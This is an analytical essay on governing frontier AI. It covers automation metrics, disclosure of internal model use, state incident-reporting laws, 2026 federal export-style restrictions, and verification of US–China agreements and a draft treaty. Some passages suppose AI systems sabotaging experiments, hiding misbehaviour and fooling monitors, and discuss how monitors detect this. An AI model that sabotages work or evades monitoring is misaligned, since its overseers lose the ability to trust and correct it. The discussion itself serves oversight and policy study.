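| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | Hiring also depends on funding |
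| Compute use | Compute spent on each activity | Companies may sort activities differently |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Chip prices affect it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Capital share is among the easiest to collect, because a company's accountants already have the figures:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

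Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on researchers and $1 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 60 percent. If AI takes over enough work for the company to cut its spending on researchers to $2 billion, the share rises to 6/9, or 67 percent. But the share would rise by the same amount, to 8/12, if compute became a third more expensive and nothing else changed. A regulator would need another figure, such as headcount, to tell these cases apart. Even headcount could mislead, because until AI can do the whole job, researchers may become more valuable and companies may hire more of them.

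To measure how researchers spend their time, the company would install software that monitors each researcher's screen and classifies their activity, probably with the help of AI. The company would then report the average share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and checking its work would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software can't record what people think about away from their desks, and it can't easily distinguish an hour of careful checking from an hour of skimming. Researchers might also object to being monitored this way.

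Subversion incidents are the most alarming item on the list, and their count is easy to misread. The company's staff would record each case in which an AI did something such as sabotage an experiment or hide its misbehaviour, along with how they found it and how much harm it could have done. Suppose AI systems make 100 such attempts in one year and the company's monitors catch 20 percent of them. The next year there are 60 attempts, and better monitors catch half. The number of reported incidents rises from 20 to 30, which looks like a worsening problem even though there were fewer attempts and the monitors caught a larger share of them.

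Staged sabotage could help regulators estimate how many real attempts go undetected. If monitors catch 20 percent of staged attempts and have detected 20 real incidents, a regulator can divide 20 by 0.2 to estimate that there were 100 attempts in all. This works only if real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is doubtful. Still, the calculation illustrates why Chan and colleagues want people to use the metrics together.

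Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. AI could do nearly all research tasks while progress still depended on one that only people could do, such as choosing the direction of research. If AI then learned to do that task too, most of the metrics would barely change, but progress could become much faster.

The other difficulty is that companies would collect nearly all the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outsiders can estimate a few figures, such as headcount, from sources like LinkedIn. For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which might use only industry-wide totals. But with so few companies at the frontier, a total might not hide much about each one.

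Companies also choose their own definitions. One version of Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. OpenAI's policy set its threshold at a model that was like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the other. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to standardise their internal tracking now, so they can share the results if they have to. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26 percent, but it covers work done with only high-level human supervision, and there is no agreement on whether that is the same as substantial automation.

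### Disclosing internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) made more specific proposals. Other writers had defined an internally deployed model as one that only its developer can use. The paper also includes publicly available models that the developer uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. This seems the better definition, because releasing a model to customers doesn't make it less able to corrupt its successor's training data.

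They want developers to answer questions in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on a few research tests, and what share of the company's internal AI use they account for.
- **Usage:** what the models do, and whether they run for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get a model to fool the monitors.
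- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves badly.

Since answering everything would be a burden, they prioritize four disclosures: which bad behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models; what safeguards are in place; and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. The review method matters because a company could truthfully say that experts review 90 percent of changes even if they only glance at each one before approving it.

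A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of AI changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and only regulators and trusted evaluators would see details that could help thieves or competitors. Reporting when a new model is released would be more convenient, but it would miss research that doesn't lead to a product.

Some of this information is already public. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before using it widely inside the company. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether that was long enough.

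Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosure can backfire. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of compute into automated research, its rivals may hurry to do the same. A company that has to publish its failings may also stop looking for them, or point to a rival with weaker controls and say that its own are good enough. Confidential reports would reduce these risks, but the public would know less.

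Some advocates of reporting admit that reports are hard to verify, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on the record and can be used against them later. This argument is not very convincing, because a written record deters lying only if somebody is likely to discover the truth, and reporting was proposed precisely because outsiders can't see inside these companies.

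Inspections are a better answer. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR examine their strongest internal models for a joint risk assessment. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. So outside inspectors can find problems that companies miss, but these companies all agreed to be inspected.

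### From the developer to the authorities

State laws have begun to make some reports compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most developed reporting rules. It applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold, and the largest of them must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage the risks, but each can choose its own tests.

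A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text at Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter.

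The office must review the developer's incident report, but the law doesn't specify what should happen next. The office or the state's attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the public will get a yearly summary, with the companies' names removed.

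The office has no power to search a company's records or order it to withdraw a model. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines for violating the published frameworks can reach $1 million. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share launch, so embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine.

The law also defines an incident narrowly. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The other incidents are catastrophic harm, which roughly means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of such harm. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report even if the law had covered the model.

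The 15-day deadline starts at discovery, which in one of Anthropic's cases came months after the event. A deadline does little to reduce such delays unless the law also requires companies to search their records.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. An early report will often be wrong or incomplete, but a regulator can use it to warn other companies, and the developer can correct it later, as California already allows.

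Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as a first among the states. An auditor can compare a company's reports with its records, which a California official who receives a one-page statement cannot do. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether enough qualified people work outside the companies. A year is also a long time in this field, and an annual audit could have missed the entire jump in automated research that Anthropic reported between March and August 2026.

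Employees can notice things between audits. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. CalMatters describes the protected group as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who stumbled on a problem might therefore have to rely on California's more general whistleblower laws. It would be simpler to protect anybody at the company who reports in good faith, since the person who first sees strange behaviour may have nothing to do with safety. (State laws like these would be little help to someone inside a secret government project.)

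### Federal access in 2026

The federal government published fewer duties and gave its officials much more discretion. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

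The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. It said that nothing in that section of the order authorised a mandatory licensing system.

This leaves out much of what happens inside AI companies. The test covers hacking but not whether a model deceives its developer or how much research the model does. The 30 days also come shortly before outsiders get the model, by which time the company may have been using it for months. Anthropic, for instance, had used Mythos widely internally during the later stages of its development.

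Ten days after the order, and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). In response to the letter, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July.

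Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules let the department tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter in this case cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners and did not specify the military use of concern.

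It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code. The department has previously said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers to copy some of its abilities. The Harvard essay describes this argument as a stretch, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's position.

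On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

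That article is by Adam Conner, who works for the Center, a left-leaning think tank. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, used the same description, calling the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the complaint is not merely partisan.

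The administration imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic. OpenAI could legally have refused the administration's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Just Security had argued in June that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. The administration still got some of the effect of a licensing system by using an export law and the fear that it might use that law again.

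The government had some reason to act against Anthropic, which had itself warned that Mythos was very good at hacking, and writing proper rules could have taken months. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because it was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards and didn't rest on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic, after the Defense Department tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, nobody outside could tell whether officials were worried about hacking or retaliating against Anthropic.

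Officials may also have lacked the skill to judge the models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, leaving an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals (Politico, quoted in PYMNTS). Khan served the other party, but the timing supports his criticism, since the letter to Anthropic came seven weeks before the deadline for the government's own test.

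The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that mainly big companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company could therefore face rules that only its larger competitors had read. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

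Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the questions in a hacking test, they could train their models to pass or fail it, and criminals might learn something from the questions. That justifies hiding the questions, but not which models need testing, who decides, how long it takes or how a company can appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided it discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also have the power to overturn the restriction. An official could still act within days under such a law, but would have to defend the decision afterwards.

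## Verifying agreements between rival states

The American government can force Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it has no such power over Alibaba, and China has none over Anthropic. If the two countries agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked Washington to support work on tools for providing that proof. The tools include new devices for data centres, as well as the inspectors, informants and spies long used in arms control.

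*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives two reasons why it is hard to verify AI agreements between rival states. The more a country lets inspectors see, the more secrets it risks losing. It is also harder to prove that something didn't happen than that it did, so a company that can easily show inspectors a permitted training run can't show them that it ran no forbidden ones.

### Declared and undeclared computers

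Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a detailed plan, which they checked in interviews with 18 experts. It covers only work that keeps thousands of high-end chips busy for months. Each country would declare its large data centres and what they were doing, and inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

- Did the declared computers do the work their owner reported?
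- Did that work comply with the agreement?
- Did the declared computers do anything else?
- Does the country have other large computers that it didn't declare?

A country could cheat on any of these four questions, and would presumably choose the one where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation on three of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the fourth, the system would have only about a 30 percent chance of catching that country.

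Baker and colleagues leave it to others to decide which rules would make AI safe. That is a large gap, because countries could faithfully keep a useless rule. For instance, if Kaplan is right, Aguirre's training cap would not constrain anyone, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking, which they call layers. Each could in principle answer all four questions, so the layers can back each other up.

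| Layer | How it works | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips keep signed records of their own work | The clearest view of each computation | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between machines | Inspectors don't have to trust the AI chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
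| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | A check on the total amount of work, even with existing chips | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Needs almost no new technology | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | May expose violations that nobody meant to reveal | Some people lie well |
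| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Needs nobody's permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, the probability that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98 percent. In practice, they would sometimes fail together. For example, a secret data centre run by a few carefully chosen officers would have no taps or meters, and no staff inclined to report it.

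The layer that relies on the AI chips themselves is probably the furthest from ready. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security features this layer would need, across its own versions and a competitor's. Companies often can't repair a flaw built into a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security.

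The verification layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 people for work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for work on Gemini, so a company that broke the rules would have to keep a lot of people quiet. But this protection will weaken as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest that some people would still have to build data centres and oversee the AI, though far fewer of them might understand what it was doing.

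### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check that a data centre did the work it declared by repeating some of it. A network tap computes hashes of the data entering and leaving the centre. A hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the data, but doesn't reveal what the data are. The inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some jobs at random, and the owner has to produce data that match the hashes and feed them into a guarded computer, which does the jobs again. Ideally the inspectors learn only whether the results agree.

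Suppose they check a share f of all jobs, and the owner has falsified k of them. Each false job escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If inspectors rerun 1 percent of the jobs, they will catch a cheat with 300 false jobs 95 percent of the time, but one with only 10 false jobs less than 10 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the second cheat, they would need to rerun about 26 percent of the jobs. Recomputation is therefore much better at catching sustained cheating than a few isolated cases. Training a frontier model in secret would normally require sustained cheating.

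In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This holds however many records there are, which makes the method practical for very large data centres.

The formula holds only if inspectors choose jobs at random, after the owner can no longer change the records, and if repeating a false job always exposes it. The jobs must be of similar size, since a 1 percent check would miss a single enormous false job 99 times out of 100. Most importantly, the log must be complete, because inspectors can't sample a job that nobody recorded.

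Even when a company reports its work honestly, rerunning a job may not give exactly the same answer, because chips round off numbers and small differences in the order of a calculation can change the result. With the method in *DiFR* (2025), an inspector runs the declared model on the same input and measures how much the new answer differs from the original. Small differences are probably harmless rounding, while larger ones suggest that the company used a different model or different settings. Training is harder to check. Inspectors could repeat random segments of a training run, but Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might fabricate records that pass, and they list tests for catching such records as an unsolved problem.

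### What the prototypes have shown

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design describes a pilot recomputation system it is building, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's published measurements cover a supporting step, the memory wipe, which erases anything a machine might be secretly storing, such as a half-trained model.

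Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how an owner can prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. The machine fills its memory with values that take a long time to calculate, and inspectors then ask for values from random places. If the answers come back quickly, the machine must have stored them, which leaves no room for anything else. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. Amodo estimates from tests on larger hardware that wiping a modern AI server would take about 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. A weekly wipe would take up less than 1 percent of the server's time without the disks and about 14 percent with them. Amodo corrected its first figures, which had left out part of the security requirement.

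Power meters have performed worse. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that power readings alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. An owner who planned for the audit could hide at least 41 percent. Under the strictest conditions, which included repeating the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that would equal the work of 5,900 chips, which at 40 percent use could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year, nearly twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

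Cankaya and colleagues have designed but not built a tap for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Both countries could watch the fibres that carry the hashes, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The tap would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but wouldn't directly prevent the work. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that such taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre costs. Taps between machines inside the building would be harder, because much more data flows there.

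The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices on H100 servers, and it has promised to publish the failures too. The field most needs this kind of evidence, because engineers have so far mostly tested separate parts on small amounts of hardware, and a state trying to cheat would challenge the devices much more than a laboratory test does. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic about simpler facts, such as how much compute a country has and where it is. The UN's scientific advisers thought inspectors could verify these already or soon.

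### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and review camera footage. They also check building designs for hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of these mechanisms with what verifying AI agreements would need.

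The IAEA's worst failure was missing undeclared work in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site while the country ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings there. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger but voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI agency would probably depend on them too.

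Chemical weapons are a closer comparison in one respect, because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit civilian plants, whose owners may protect trade secrets. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. In September 2017 inspectors correctly confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but the declaration was incomplete. Six months later, attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

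AI inspectors would have one advantage over both agencies, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a few kilograms of plutonium or a flask of nerve agent. But occasional visits would reveal much less than they do with plutonium, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot and a forbidden training job on the same day.

Rivals can also begin with joint experiments. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping later arms-control agreements, but warns that cooperation between rivals also carries risks.

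AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes verifying an agreement without new devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read their messages, code and computing logs. Audits of chip makers would help find hidden projects. The essay argues that the companies' secrets already leak through spies, hackers and departing staff, so inspections would give away less than they seem to.

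Inspectors who can read everything could start sooner than a system of taps, and they could enforce subtle rules, such as limits on automated research. The essay's comparison with Americans and Russians counting each other's warheads is weaker, because those inspectors counted covered objects and did not read the blueprints. An inspector who reads an AI company's code learns how to build its product. Even if spies could steal much of this information, a government might reasonably refuse to hand over the rest.

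### Plan A and the Manchester Compact

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments accept that loss of secrecy. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*.

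In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, describes how the two rival countries would verify their agreement. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move those chips to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be found, and thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

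The missing 1.5 percent would let a country with 10 million H100-equivalents hide 150,000 of them. At 40 percent use, these could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for nearly nineteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The group calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan has a time limit partly for this reason and partly because the deal might collapse. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying.

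Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first two principles were to buy time and to make research transparent. Publishing everything would let outsiders judge whether new systems were safe and stop one company from gaining a secret lead. But it would also give every new method to whoever was running the hidden chips. Governments could let companies withhold the most dangerous details, but then outsiders would know less about the risks. The estimate of a decade seems to me the shakiest part of the plan, because algorithmic progress could shorten it considerably.

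Britain has proposed something much milder. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". This would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would be a poor way to enforce a limit on training. It could still prepare rivals for a stricter agreement by getting them used to reporting incidents to each other.

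### When knowledge makes a race worse

Bostrom's paper on openness cited a model in which developers take more risks once they know how close their rivals are. The model comes from "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

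Suppose everybody knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can overtake by taking slightly less care than s − Δ. It gains by doing this if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, its score if it lets the leader win. The most care the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes care of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

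The average risk depends on what the teams know. These are the results for two completely hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum:

| Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. But real AI companies already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so monitoring would mostly move them from the third column to the fourth. That move leaves the risk unchanged in one case and adds about eight percentage points in the other. With less enmity, it can lower the risk. If e is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent, provided the leader takes as much care as its lead allows.

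The teams in this model also can't make agreements or check each other's precautions. In the case with a 50 percent risk, each team has a 25 percent chance of winning safely. If both took full care, each would have a 50 percent chance, but neither can trust the other to do so. Verification could solve this problem. So although the model is a good argument against publishing a ranking of capabilities, it is a weak argument against letting inspectors confirm that both sides are taking precautions.

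### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. Each would hold back because it expected this response. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

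Critics object that a state can't reliably tell when a rival is getting close to an AI breakthrough. The breakthrough may be a better training method run on computers that look the same from outside, which is much harder to detect than a nuclear missile launch. OpenAI's own leaders missed the significance of what their research models were doing, and outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. Foreign spies could easily make similar mistakes.

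Some invented numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Spies would notice a real breakthrough 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

A state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

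Defenders of the idea can reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect knowledge. Large AI projects employ many people and use conspicuous data centres, and a government that fears sabotage may hold back even if it isn't sure its rival would notice. This is plausible, but a state that notices a rival's project late may strike in a panic.

If inspections reduced the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, about 83 percent of alarms would be correct. Inspections would also give each side a list of targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Plan A calls both for inspections and for each side to remain able to destroy the other's AI computers if the agreement breaks down.

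## Banning some AI research and enforcing the ban

Plan A would slow AI down by controlling chips, with all AI research published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, also proposes controlling chips, but wants some of the research made illegal. In November 2025 its staff published the most detailed plan for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on how each would work and which older treaties it borrows from. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign it, and suggest that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as telling each other about large training runs in advance.

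### The draft treaty

The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and update the limits, though either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally be refused them.

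| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP |
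| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the great powers to scrap dozens of warships.

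MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Each country would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on its territory and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of the smaller monitored clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". Once the Executive Council ordered one, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. This looks like a serious flaw, even though both would still have their spies, because they are the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule,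 under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

A country that kept doing banned work, whether or not it had signed the treaty, would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters.

### Controlled and banned research

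Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods of spreading a training run over many places, which would let developers avoid monitored sites
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The ban covers chip research partly because an efficient data centre uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

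Restricted research is either controlled or banned. Scientists may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and let the Technical Body's Research Controls division review it. Nobody may do banned research, and governments may not fund, host, teach or publish it, so a company couldn't escape the ban by hiring a researcher in one country to operate chips in another.

The draft leaves it to the Research Controls division to sort topics into the two classes. The division would have a representative from every member country and would answer questions from researchers unsure where their work fell. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, so the United States and China would have the final say over what the world's computer scientists may study.

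Under Article IX, national governments would be mainly responsible for enforcing the ban. Each would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explained the rules to them and punished violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, since someone doing permitted research might find a much better way to train AI. The ban would go further than the secrecy laws for nuclear weapons because it would restrict what people may research as well as what they may reveal.

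Because governments wouldn't trust each other to police their own scientists, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do restricted work, track where they worked afterwards, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives for researchers who lose their jobs. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so the scientists would be less tempted to sell their skills to other governments.

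### Why limit research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. One is that algorithms keep improving. Even at the threefold yearly rate, this would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. The rate may be much higher. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall sixtyfold a year. At that rate, what took 10^24 FLOP one year would take less than 2 × 10^22 the next.

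Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Regulators can lower their limits on a schedule to keep up with steady progress, but they might get no warning of a jump.

The last reason concerns methods other than deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that all frontier models use. An approach copied more closely from the brain, for example, might need so much less compute that a treaty centered on chips would barely restrict it. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, since no such method has come close to matching deep learning. The draft allows for restricting other approaches later if they start to look promising.

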